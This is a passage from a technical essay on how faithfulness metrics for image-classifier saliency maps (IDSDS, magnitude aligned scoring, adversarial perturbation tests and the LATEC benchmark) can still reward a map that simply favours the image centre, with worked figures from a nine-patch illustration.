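Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 attribution methods with IDSDS and found that integrated gradients can beat methods based on feature maps or perturbations. This result is closer to the deletion ranks in LATEC than to the ROAD ranks, even though both IDSDS and ROAD were designed to prevent the same leak.

IDSDS solves the problem of unfamiliar images more convincingly than a new replacement value does, but it still rewards position. In the nine-patch illustration, the average rank correlations are:

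| Map | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Evidence first, other patches in random order | 0.55 |
| Central | 0.20 |
| Random order | 0 |

The top score is below 1 because the map ranks the other eight patches even though deleting any of them changes nothing. The central map's score is 36% of the way from that of a random order to that of a map that always puts the evidence first, the same as on insertion. Each fall measures only the evidence in one patch, and the central map's ranks match the falls on average because the evidence is usually near the middle.

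Single deletions also miss redundant evidence. If an object covers four patches and any one of them is enough for the classifier, deleting one patch at a time never lowers the output. That leaves no drop in output to correlate with the map, whether the map is central or faithful.

### Scoring the map's values

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, object that deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Their metric, magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), adds a penalty if the map's values don't match the changes in the output. For insertion it is

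MAS = mean(MRₖ) − mean(|MRₖ − DRₖ|)

MRₖ is the class probability after step k, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and DRₖ is the share of the map's total value in the pixels restored so far. For deletion, both curves fall, and the penalty is added because a lower score is better.

In one of their examples, a noisy map of a warplane scored 0.992 before the penalty and a cleaner map scored 0.975. Penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reduced these scores to 0.809 and 0.908, so the cleaner map ranked higher.

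The width σ of a central map now matters because it determines how quickly the map's total value builds up. A designer could choose σ to match the average rise in probability. If the probability has typically completed 63% of its rise when 10% of the pixels have been restored, a σ of about 28 pixels gives the same build-up on a 224 × 224 image. The match would be poor for many individual images, so the penalty would not disappear.

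In the nine-patch illustration, an average penalty of 0.284 lowers the insertion score of a central map, with almost all of its value in the centre patch, from 0.716 to 0.43. A random order with nearly equal values scores 0.23, and a map with all its value on the evidence scores 1. (These figures leave out a final rescaling step.) The central map's score is therefore 26% of the way from random to perfect, down from 36% before the penalty. MAS reduces the reward for position in this example but doesn't remove it.

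Walker and colleagues also show that MAS ranks methods more consistently from image to image. For three methods on a ResNet-101 with ImageNet, Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement between images, rose from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the rankings are correct. If most images have their evidence near the centre, a metric that rewards centrality would also rank methods consistently.

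### Small changes instead of removal

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, raise or lower every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 instead of removing pixels. They change each pixel in whichever direction the gradient suggests will increase the classifier's loss. Such adversarial changes can mislead a classifier although a person can hardly see them. The test then undoes the changes from the most to the least salient pixel and measures the area under the probability curve, where a higher score is better.

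The curves moved in one direction much more consistently than those of the older tests. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, while on ordinary deletion it fell or stayed level in only 65%.

As a further check, Nieradzik and colleagues scored two control maps, uniform noise and the output of an edge detector, alongside 14 real methods. They expected noise to come last and edges second to last for each of 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network:

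| Test | Noise last | Edges second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion, starting from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion, starting from a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On deletion, the noise map's average score was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. On the new test, which uses adversarial changes, noise scored 0.281 and Grad-CAM 0.477. This is good evidence that the new test does not reward scattered damage as deletion does. But neither control map is weighted towards the centre of the image, so the result can't rule out a centrality bias.

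A short calculation suggests the bias remains. For a change this small, undoing it at pixel i lowers the loss by about |gᵢ|/255, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that pixel. A fixed map should therefore do well if it ranks pixels by the average size of their gradients. If these gradients tend to be larger on the object than on the background, their average will peak near the middle of a typical photograph, and a central map will beat a random order. Nieradzik and colleagues didn't test this.

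The same calculation may explain why SmoothGrad and the plain gradient took the top two places on all three datasets. The ideal order for such small changes sorts the pixels by the size of the gradient. The adversarial changes seem to favour the methods that match them, much like the replacement values in the linear case.

The test also measures something different from deletion. The object in the middle stays visible throughout, so the score shows where the classifier is sensitive to tiny changes, which may not be where its evidence is.

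### Averaging over many metrics

One could combine the many imperfect tests and hope that their errors cancel out. LATEC, by Klein and colleagues, does this for 11 faithfulness metrics. It ranks the methods on each metric separately, averages the ranks, and reports the spread as a sign of how far the metrics disagree.

Faithfulness metrics disagree a great deal. For the 14 methods that work on every network, the ranks from different metrics agreed significantly more closely than random ranks in only 44% of tests on average. For Expected Gradients, which is related to integrated gradients, the ranks did so in every test.

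Averaging 11 metrics reduces errors that differ between them, dividing the variance by 11 if the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the metrics share. At least six of the 11 (pixel flipping, region perturbation, insertion, deletion, IROF and ROAD) remove or restore parts of the image in the order given by the map. If all six raised a central map's score by the same amount and the other five didn't raise it, the average would keep 6/11 of the increase, or about 55%. The other five may share the bias, since several of them also compare the map with the effect of changing parts of the image.

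A shared bias could make a ranking look more reliable. If every metric scores a map higher for being central, the map's ranks will have a small spread across metrics. Klein and colleagues use this spread to judge how trustworthy an average rank is, which is sensible when the metrics' errors are independent but can't reveal an error they share.

Adding metrics for other properties would not necessarily help. Besides faithfulness, LATEC covers robustness, where it is hard to outscore a map that never changes, and complexity, where the centred Gaussian did poorly in Stassin and colleagues' tests. Averaging the three categories could therefore raise or lower a central map's rank for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Klein and colleagues avoid this by reporting them separately. LATEC has no separate category for randomisation tests, which would directly penalise a map for ignoring the network.

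Klein and colleagues left out synthetic control maps because LATEC is meant to compare methods with one another, not to establish whether any of them is faithful. The best average faithfulness rank for images, 4.8 for DeepLIFT SHAP, therefore doesn't show how far the method is ahead of a central map. Klein and colleagues have published all 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores, so someone could add a central map as an eighteenth entry without rerunning the attribution methods.
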